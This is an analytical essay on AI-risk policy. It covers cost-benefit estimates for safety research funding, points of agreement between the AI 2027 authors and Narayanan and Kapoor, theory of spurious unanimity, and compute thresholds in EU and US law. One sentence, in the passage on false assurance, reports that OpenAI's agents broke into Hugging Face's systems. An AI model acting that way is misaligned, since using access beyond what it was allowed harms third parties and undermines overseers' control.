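If we count all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case yields only about 42 cents in benefits. The best budget is then zero in that case and in most of the random runs, and spending is worthwhile only for experts whose credence is above roughly 2.4%. Jones's headline result is therefore weak support for spending 1% of GDP, even among moderately worried experts.

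A much smaller budget could still be worthwhile, because the model's estimate of what the first few billion dollars would achieve is very pessimistic. If it takes a whole year's GDP to halve the removable risk, an extra $1 billion removes only about 0.001% of that risk. A sceptic who knows of cheap, neglected projects would reject that assumption. The case for a modest increase depends on whether such projects exist, which the model doesn't address.

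### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a specific list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the measures would together cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a global catastrophe in the coming decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. This reduction in risk would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

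They then value those lives cautiously, at $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. They also assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and that the benefits come only at the end of the decade, and they discount future benefits by 7% a year. The reduction in risk is still worth $646 billion. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

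The 0.1 points are Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours in every respect we know about, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. Someone who thinks AI is harmless could agree because of the pandemic measures, so the list can pass the test as a whole even if its AI portion fails. The pandemic measures make up most of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley argue that they would be worth the money even if they only prevented pandemics like Covid.

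The AI portion, research on safety and governance, costs up to $10 billion over the decade. On the same cautious assumptions, it breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century. On that estimate, the research needs to remove only about 0.15% of this decade's share of the risk. For a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, spread evenly over the rest of the century, it needs to remove about 12%. That is a demanding standard, although research done now might also make later decades safer.

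### What a sceptic's credence would pay for

A simpler calculation shows how much the credence matters. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk, then for an expert with a credence of 0.001 it is worth $10 million × 0.001 × 0.1, or $1,000 a person. Spread over 20 years, that is $50 a person each year, or about $17 billion a year for 340 million Americans. At a credence of 0.25, the value is 250 times larger, about $4.25 trillion a year, or 15% of US GDP.

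The higher figure extrapolates far beyond the risks the method normally covers. Agencies derive the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid risks of around one in 10,000, and few people could pay $250,000 to avoid a risk of one in 40. The lower figure may be too high, because the sceptics' 0.1% covers the period to 2100. If the country has to keep paying for 75 years, the same benefit justifies spending only about $4.5 billion a year. On the other hand, both figures leave out the benefit to people outside the United States.

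Actual spending is lower than any of these amounts. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of grant-makers, lists donations that add up to roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, a foundation, accounts for more than half of each year's total. Some of the money appears twice, and many of the figures are best guesses, such as the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation. That foundation's own pledge, in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, is for at least $1 billion over a year, but this also covers medical research and jobs.

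These totals leave out spending by governments and AI companies. The public programmes with published figures are small. Canada's national programme for AI safety research awarded $2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), and Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants from the US National Science Foundation. Company spending could be much larger. Even if including it doubled the 2026 total, that would be about $3.6 billion, roughly a fifth of $17 billion.

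If current research removes a tenth of the risk, a sceptic should be glad that somebody paid for it, but it doesn't follow that the sceptic should want to spend more. That depends on what the extra money would achieve, and donors have presumably funded many of the best projects already. Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't settle whether to go beyond the current level either, because their $10 billion over a decade is $1 billion a year, which is less than donors expect to give in 2026.

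Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of spending removes another 1% of the risk. For an expert with a credence of 0.001, a doubling is worth $34 billion, or $1.7 billion a year over 20 years. Doubling the 2025 budget would have been well worth the extra $0.55 billion a year. Doubling the 2026 budget would cost an extra $1.8 billion a year, slightly more than it is worth, but raising it to about $2.4 billion would still be worthwhile. For an expert with a credence of 0.25, each doubling is worth $425 billion a year, and the best annual budget is around $600 billion.

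The sceptic's answer also depends on the other assumptions. If each doubling removed 5% of the risk, the sceptic would favour about $12 billion a year. If each doubling removed only 1% and the payments had to continue until 2100, the sceptic would have wanted only a slight increase even in 2025.

It is also unclear how much money safety research will receive if governments do nothing. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. His projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has since done so. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, it would more than double the field's 2026 funding.

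The money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raises the possibility that the leading AI companies could lose 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several big safety donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. A commenter on a draft suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be far less useful if AI had stalled. That may be true for catastrophic risk, but a research group that closes in a slump can't easily reopen when progress resumes.

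### Research that makes things worse

The calculations so far assume that safety research lowers the risk at least a little, but some people think it can raise it. Methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful, which attracts investment and may speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Research can also give false assurance if a flawed test leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related argument that the language of safety can weaken the standards for acceptable risk.

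An expert might think a research programme has an 80% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 20% chance of raising it by half. This expert would expect the programme to raise the risk by 2% on average. A higher estimate of the damage from a catastrophe would not justify the programme, because it would only increase the harm this expert expects from it. If even one expert holds this view, the programme is not worth funding on every expert's view.

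One could reply that the expert has objected to only one programme, and the government can fund a different one. Spending passes the test if there is any programme that every expert expects to be worth its cost. The government could leave out work that mainly makes models more capable and pay for work that mainly helps defenders. Separating the two is difficult because the skills that let a model find and fix security holes also help attackers exploit them. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), a call for proposals from an AI company, presents the hypothesis that some skills, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, favour defenders. It offers credits worth up to $50,000 for research on questions such as whether training can improve those skills without much improving the ones that also help attackers. Until someone shows that it can, experts may reasonably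 disagree about which projects are safe to fund.

Safety researchers themselves disagree about this. In a discussion begun by Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, one participant wrote that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, had probably been "pretty bad" for the field. The objection was that the people who worked on it could have done something better, not that the research itself was dangerous. But if new money draws scarce researchers away from more valuable projects, it can still leave the risk higher than it would have been without the money.

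Another reply is that companies will develop the commercially useful techniques anyway, so public money for the neglected parts of safety does little to speed up AI progress. The advocacy group ARI argues that the market provides too little work on checking whether AI systems are safe, and that philanthropy is too limited to make up for it. It cites biomedical research, where funding from the US National Institutes of Health increased the number of patents without displacing private investment. This precedent suggests that companies would not cut their own safety budgets in response to public funding, but it also supports the worry about spillovers, because it suggests that public research money speeds up commercial innovation.

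The source of the money can affect the answer. An article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) describes Jones's idea of funding safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that AI companies use to train their models. The tax would make computing power more expensive, which might offset some of the acceleration that the research causes. It would also have drawbacks of its own, so each expert would have to judge the tax and the research together.

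The natural remedy for false assurance is to pay people who are free to report bad news. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds. Stan points out that this kind of scrutiny increasingly depends on fortunes that rise and fall with AI companies' valuations. Public money would reduce that dependence. But an expert who thinks companies will ignore bad results and advertise good ones wouldn't be satisfied unless a regulator could act on the investigators' findings.

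Some research may be worth paying for even if an AI catastrophe never happens. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that AI accidents will be a normal part of life and that countries which prepare for them can gain a lasting competitive advantage. If research removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, spending $1.8 billion a year for 20 years breaks even at a credence of about 0.01%. Below that, and certainly for someone like LeCun, whose credence is effectively zero, only benefits that don't depend on a catastrophe can justify the cost.

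### How far the agreement goes

If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-off increase of $1 billion in safety research funding breaks even for the United States if it lowers the probability of extinction by about one in 3.4 million. An expert who puts that probability at 0.001 would have to believe that the money removes at least 1/3,400 of the risk, while for an expert at 0.25, 1/850,000 would be enough. Research on neglected problems could plausibly remove 1/3,400 of the risk, although that share is about 25 times what Jones's baseline assumptions imply for the same sum.

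Some increase is therefore robustly better than the status quo for a panel whose credences run from 0.001 to 0.25, as long as the government can find a programme that meets this condition for the sceptics and that no member expects to backfire. The members would still disagree about how large the increase should be. With the 1% per doubling assumed earlier, the sceptics would stop increasing spending at $2.4 billion a year and the concerned group at around $600 billion. The sceptics would support $10 billion a year only if they expected about four times as much from each doubling. The two groups also want researchers to study different things.

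## Which policies do the opposed camps already accept?

The case for spending a little more on safety research depended on guesses about what the money would achieve. Another way to find policies justified across the range of expert credences is to look at what people who publicly disagree about the future of AI are already willing to support.

Two rival accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of any human. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control.

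### The joint essay of November 2025

In July 2025 members of both teams attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which later published Lohn's brief. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who also attended, then drafted a statement of what the two teams agreed on. Three *AI 2027* authors, together with Narayanan and Kapoor, rewrote it until it represented their views, and Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

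All six agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to act in line with people's values and expectations, and that research on it deserves investment. They name four areas: monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, mechanistic interpretability, supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, and studying how training carries over to new situations. They also think no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.

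The essay's most detailed proposals concern openness. Developers of frontier models would have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors would test the models during and after training. Whistleblowers would get stronger protection, and outside researchers would get legal "safe harbors". Governments would hire enough technical experts to follow the industry and would watch for a secret "intelligence explosion" inside a company, meaning a rapid, self-accelerating rise in AI's abilities.

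Officials would need to know what to watch for. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in its discussions of advanced AI thought definitions based on benchmarks (the standard tests of AI ability) were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can do things such as automate a large part of research and development.

The two teams hold some of these positions for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as one useful safeguard among several. *AI 2027* agrees about today's systems but expects the other safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so a great deal depends on solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but agree that a secret one would be dangerous.

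This is good evidence that the proposals appeal to people with very different expectations, but six people can't speak for the whole field. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI has no established process for forming an expert consensus on policy like the one the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change runs for climate science. All six also believe that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, so they don't represent people who think it is mostly hype. And they don't estimate what any of the proposals would cost, so their agreement that audits are "beneficial" doesn't establish that an auditing rule is robustly better than the status quo.

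### Which of the forecasts have already failed?

The essay also contains forecasts, some of which already look too cautious. It predicted that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to "independently discover new science". In November 2026, Andreas Maier reported that OpenAI had that month released an AI-generated proof of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, a problem researchers had worked on for decades. The forecast was therefore wrong, at least for mathematics, more than two years before the date it covered.

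The essay also predicted that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods before "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The essay said AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and many tests that were hard in 2025 are already largely solved.

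Their caution about everyday reliability has held up better. They said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work. It is too early to judge the *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI (2030, 2033 and 2035).

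Most of the policy proposals don't depend on these forecasts. If progress is faster than the authors expected, alignment research becomes more urgent, and auditors and government experts have more to find. The authors say they want legislation that makes sense whatever the timeline.

Two points depend more on timing. The essay welcomes the spread of AI through the economy, but the *AI 2027* team regards AI as a normal technology only until strong AGI is close, so the sooner that happens, the sooner they would presumably stop welcoming rapid adoption. They also think it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people should remain in control. The teams' agreement about critical systems therefore covers current AI and may not last.

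### A test that checks one end of the range

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose a general test for policies. Because they distrust estimates of the risk, they want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends building resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong, and sorts resilience measures into four groups. It calls the first three "no regret" policies, which help however AI turns out.

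| Group | Examples | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | A free press, fair labour markets | Helps in any future |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Helps in any future |
| Direct protection | Early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders | Helps in any future |
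| Spreading AI and power more widely | Open models, competition between developers, several regulators instead of one | Helps if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control |

The fourth group includes open models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people using AI for their own ends, from terrorism to exploitative business practices, and about a few companies gaining too much power. If many organisations have capable AI, defenders can use it too, and a flaw in one company's model does less damage. But if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, wide availability lets more people build or release one.

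A reader's comment under the 2024 essay asks whether the policies should also help if the risk is high, a condition the test leaves out. The five-package example shows why this matters. Suppose the government could also promote open models, which would bring a net benefit of 5 units from competition and wider access but raise the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, from p to 1.1p. These figures are also invented. The expected loss would be −5 + 1100p, compared with 1000p for doing nothing.

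With no risk, promoting open models leaves the country 5 units better off, so the policy passes the test. It is still better than doing nothing at p = 0.001, where the expected loss is −3.9 with the policy and 1 without it. The expected losses are equal at p = 0.05. At p = 0.25, the expected loss is 270 with the policy and 250 without it, so the most worried expert would reject it.

The test can also be too strict. The research package costs 0.05 units, and its only benefit in the example is a lower risk of catastrophe. It therefore fails the test if the risk is zero, even though every expert with a credence between 0.001 and 0.25 thinks it is worth buying. For a panel whose lowest credence is 0.001, the government should check the policy at 0.001 and 0.25, not at zero. Those two checks are enough only if the experts agree about the policy's effects.

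The Knight First Amendment Institute essay broadens the test to favor policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their key assumptions turn out to be wrong. This version covers both ends of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth group fails it, but still advise governments to pursue these measures "cautiously" and be ready to change course. That may work for a competition rule, which a government can repeal, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

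The AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027* thinks Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate the conflict over open models. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team writes that it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones do, and would focus on regulating companies and on treaties between countries. Limits on the biggest companies might also help open developers compete.

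They do reject the claim that spreading AI widely makes it easier for governments to respond to shocks. They compare this to a government trying to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack, which would be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The disagreement is therefore partly about the effects of open models, so better estimates of p would not settle it.

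The same reply calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" and lists proposals that both teams share: transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. But the AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor would give existential risk less weight when reducing it conflicts with other goals. The *AI 2027* team thinks governments should make such choices knowing that AI could be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

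### RAND's search for common ground

RAND published another attempt at agreement, this time about national strategy, in March 2026. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things before it can enjoy the benefits of AI. One is a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their own lives. The other is an international security system stable enough for rival countries to build it. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation, emphasises the report's claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures in which they can no longer determine their own course.

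Hardly anyone would oppose these aims, partly because they leave the means open. One expert might think that a stable security system requires a pause, and another that it requires American superiority. Neither expert can calculate an expected loss until someone specifies a policy.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a second RAND paper, is more specific about means. It recommends that the United States neither race towards AGI nor try to slow it down, but prepare to avoid disaster whichever course the technology takes, including by making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter other countries' AI-enabled weapons. Making the industry more resilient resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures. The weapons countermeasures are less likely to win general agreement, because an expert who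 fears a military AI race could expect them to make it worse.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People may agree on a specific policy for reasons that contradict each other. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their old way of life, while the others expect it to make life slightly more convenient and leave the old ways intact. An international organisation has offered to build the bridge once the people agree, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to go ahead.

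The mathematics is simple. Suppose policy a leads to outcome c if an event E happens and to outcome d if it doesn't, while policy b does the reverse. Let P(E) be a person's probability for E, and let U(c) and U(d) be how much that person values the outcomes. The person prefers a to b if

$$\bigl(2P(E)-1\bigr)\bigl(U(c)-U(d)\bigr) > 0$$

Someone who thinks E likely and prefers c satisfies this condition, because both factors are positive. So does someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers d, because both factors are negative. These two people disagree about what will happen and about what would be good, but their disagreements cancel out.

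Mongin argues that a policymaker needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The people's own reasons could supply one, but here they point in opposite directions, so the policymaker has no reason either to follow their shared preference or to do the opposite. Mongin considers a stricter principle, under which agreement is binding only if people also agree on the underlying probabilities and values. Experts on AI would almost never meet that standard.

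*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a weaker condition. A deal meets it if everybody could hold the same belief and still want the deal. Suppose two people bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One puts the chance at two thirds and the other at one third, so both expect to win. No shared probability would make both of them want the bet, so the bet fails the condition.

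Their second example passes. An inventor is 90% confident that a start-up will succeed but is unwilling to risk her own money, so she offers an investor half the profit in return for the $1 million it needs. The investor thinks the chance of success is only 30%, but the deal is still worth accepting at those odds. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would also accept it if they agreed on 50%.

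### Do the camps agree about research?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe research funding as an area where compromise is healthy. They think safety research concentrates too much on what models could do and too little on how criminals and other attackers actually use them, and they want more funding for the latter. The AI Futures Project objects that this compromise would give still more to the side that already has most of the resources. By its count, papers at the main AI conferences on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one.

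Both camps might vote for a "safety research fund" while expecting it to pay for different things. Suppose the fund costs $6 million, and its director will later choose either an alignment programme or a misuse programme. One camp thinks the alignment programme would bring $10 million of benefits and the misuse programme none. The other camp thinks the reverse. Each is 80% sure the director will choose the programme it favours, so each expects $8 million of benefits and supports the fund.

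Each camp will think the fund worth its price only if it sees at least a 60% chance that the director will choose the option it favours. The two chances can't both be 60%, so the camps agree to spend public money on the fund only because they forecast the director's choice differently. If the alignment camp is right about the research and the other camp is right about the director, the fund's expected benefit is only $2 million.

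If the government decides how to divide the money before it asks for support, the camps' agreement no longer depends on guessing what the director will do. Suppose it splits the fund equally and half a programme brings half the benefit. Each camp then expects a benefit worth $5 million, so both would reject the fund if it cost $6 million and accept it if it cost $4 million.

The joint essay names four areas of alignment research that both teams want to support, which is more informative than a general call for safety research. It doesn't specify how much to spend on them or how to weigh them against studies of misuse. A government that wanted both camps' support could fund these four areas alongside research on how attackers use AI, with a fixed share for each.

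### When is agreement enough to act on?

The problem in the bridge example arises because people want different outcomes. Experts on AI mostly agree that a catastrophe would be terrible, which makes their agreement on a policy more useful. If they all value the outcomes the same way, and each thinks a policy would reduce the expected loss, the policy is worth adopting whichever of them is right, and on any mixture of their probability distributions. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a principle of this kind, which Danan and colleagues proposed in 2016: society should respect unanimous preferences when people don't disagree about the value of the outcomes.

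Such a policy even passes a stricter test than Gilboa's. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, require a deal to be good for everyone involved according to each person's beliefs. In their example, an entrepreneur who is 90% sure of success will work 16 hours a day for three years if an investor puts up the money. The investor, who puts the chance at 30%, is happy to invest but thinks the entrepreneur is making a mistake. The deal passes the test of a single shared belief, because both would want it at 90%, but it fails the stricter one. This can't happen when experts share the same values, because if one expert's beliefs imply that a policy is good by that expert's values, they also imply that it is good by everyone else's.

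Even this stricter test can miss a way for a policy to fail, as the director's fund shows. If the camps share the same values, the fund passes because it is worth its price on each camp's full set of beliefs. It fails to be worth its price only if one camp is right about the research and the other about the director, a combination that neither believes. A credal set containing just the experts' distributions and their mixtures doesn't include that combination as a separate distribution, so a government that takes it seriously has to add it.

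Governments also shouldn't treat a policy as supported just because nobody is prepared to rule it out. Kurata and Nakamura imagine two politicians who both think that the probability of some event lies between 20% and 80%. Under a reform, the first politician would gain 30 units if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, and the reverse is true for the second. Each would expect to gain from the reform at some probability in the range, so neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good. But together they would lose 40 units whether or not the event happened, so the reform is certain to do more harm than good.

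The AI camps also differ in some of their values. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they doubt that anyone can quantify the loss of freedom. The *AI 2027* team also values freedom, but would weigh it against what could be an enormous danger. The camps' agreement is therefore most useful for policies that restrict people little, or whose benefits don't depend on who is right about the future.

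Whistleblower protection is a good example of a policy both camps accept. *AI 2027* supports letting employees reveal a secret leap in capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with ordinary failures and misuse. The same law covers both kinds of disclosure, so either camp would still have a reason to want it if its forecast proved wrong. Incident reporting has the same advantage if the rules cover near misses with advanced systems as well as everyday harms.

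The case for more technical experts in government is a little less secure. One camp may support the policy because it expects well-informed officials to see the danger and impose limits, and the other because it expects them to see that limits are unnecessary. Each camp's support would then depend on officials reaching the conclusion it expects. The agreement is still sound if both camps would accept findings that went against them, which is easier to check if they say beforehand what those findings would be. The joint essay's six authors have made a start on this, and say they are working on measurements that would help show which of their two futures is arriving.

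## Are compute thresholds justified for every expert?

Both camps support whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but a law requiring them must specify which developers it covers. Most laws on frontier AI use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations, above which extra duties apply. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's strictest duties begin.

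### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10²³ | Technical documentation, copyright policy | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ | The same, plus testing the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting incidents, cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publishing a safety plan and risk assessments, reporting incidents within 15 days (24 hours if urgent), whistleblower protection | January 2026 |
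| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publishing a safety plan and risk assessments, reporting incidents within 72 hours (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | January 2027 |

The EU figures come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS. The EU's AI Office can also put a smaller model in the upper tier, and a developer whose model is above the line can argue that it is an exception. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed some of the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cobalt.

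SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation (ZwillGen). The RAISE Act takes effect a year later (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York's legislators cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

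Davis Polk notes that both states count later fine-tuning towards the training compute total and impose the heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) still requires smaller developers above the compute threshold to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws now amount to a national standard in practice.

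By autumn 2026 no federal law had replaced the state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and an order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft would override state laws for three years, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would also add federal requirements for frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but would let the government block unsafe models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little sign of agreement in September.

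### One threshold, two duties

A threshold only determines which models a rule covers. Whether the rule is worth having depends mostly on what developers above the line have to do. Suppose that a new model has a probability p of causing $10 billion of harm. If a duty costs c and removes a share r of the risk, and the harm would be H, the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{r\,H}$$

Two invented duties for this model show how the break-even point can vary. A reporting duty costs $1 million and cuts the chance of harm by 5%, because officials sometimes spot a problem in time, so it breaks even when the probability of harm is 0.2%. A licence costs $500 million, including the delay it causes, and halves the chance of harm, so it breaks even at 10%. The table shows the expected net benefit of each duty in millions of dollars.

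| Chance of harm without either duty | Reporting | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.5 | −495 |
| 0.2% | 0 | −490 |
| 1% | +4 | −450 |
| 10% | +49 | 0 |
| 25% | +124 | +750 |

If the experts' credences run from 0.1% to 25%, nearly the whole range is high enough to justify the reporting requirement, but only the upper part is high enough to justify the licence, even if both apply at the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reporting still isn't robustly better than the status quo for this panel, because an expert with a credence of 0.1% expects it to cost twice what it saves. It would be if the government could reduce the cost to below $500,000.

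The licence is better than the cheaper reporting duty only at credences above about 11.1%. An expert with a credence of 10.5% would prefer the licence to doing nothing, but would prefer reporting to either.

These verdicts assume that all experts agree on how much risk the duties remove. An expert who expects officials not to read the reports might think that reporting removes only 0.1% of the risk. Reporting would then break even at 10%, the same as the licence.

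The size of the harm matters just as much. New York's law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. For a $1 billion harm, reporting breaks even at a credence of 2% and the licence at 100%, so no credence could justify the licence. Human extinction would cost the United States alone $3.4 quadrillion, at $10 million a life, and the licence would then break even at a credence of about one in 3.4 million. A sceptic who gives extinction a 0.1% chance, spread evenly over 500 models, has a credence of one in 500,000 for each. Even this sceptic should want the licence, provided they believe it would halve the risk. To oppose licensing as a protection against extinction, such a sceptic would have to dispute its effects or its assumed cost, or reject this way of valuing extinction.

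CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed while moderate ones became law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown requirement. This pattern fits the break-even figures, but it's weak evidence for them, because AI companies lobbied against the heavier duties and would have done so whether or not those duties benefited the public. Support for transparency extends beyond the two camps of the joint essay. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

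### Where to draw the line

A threshold that is too low applies the duty to harmless models, while one that is too high exempts dangerous ones. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret.

Suppose a government lowers its threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, which covers fifteen more models. Extending the reporting duty to them costs $15 million. If only one of the fifteen is dangerous, the change is worthwhile when that model has more than a 3% chance of causing the $10 billion harm. Extending the licence to them costs $7.5 billion, which is more than the $5 billion saved by halving the harm, even if the harm were certain. A government can therefore set a much lower threshold for a cheap duty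 than for an expensive one, as the EU does with its two tiers.

The risk per model also depends on how many models are above the threshold. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If 480 models shared that risk equally and independently, each would have about a 0.2% chance of causing such a disaster. That matches the break-even probability for reporting, although the break-even calculation uses a slightly different harm. With twice as many models, each model's chance would be below break-even.

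Experts can agree on the total risk and still disagree about the threshold. Suppose 18 models are above 10²⁵, three of them are above 10²⁶, and two experts both see a 3% chance that one of the 18 will cause the $10 billion harm. One expert thinks only the three largest models could do it, which gives each of them a 1% chance. On this view, a reporting duty that starts at 10²⁶ saves $5 million per model and costs $1 million. The other expert thinks all 18 are equally dangerous, which gives each a chance of about 0.17%. The same duty then saves about $0.8 million per model, less than it costs, and misses five sixths of the risk. The experts disagree about how well compute tracks danger, so better estimates of the total risk wouldn't settle the matter.

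### How well does compute track danger?

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the standard defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, so they would use it only as a first filter to select models for further evaluation, such as tests for dangerous abilities. The results would then determine what safeguards the developer needs.

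Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker expects thresholds in their current form to fail, partly because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of the bill also feared that a threshold nobody could update would eventually cover routine models and miss efficient, dangerous ones.

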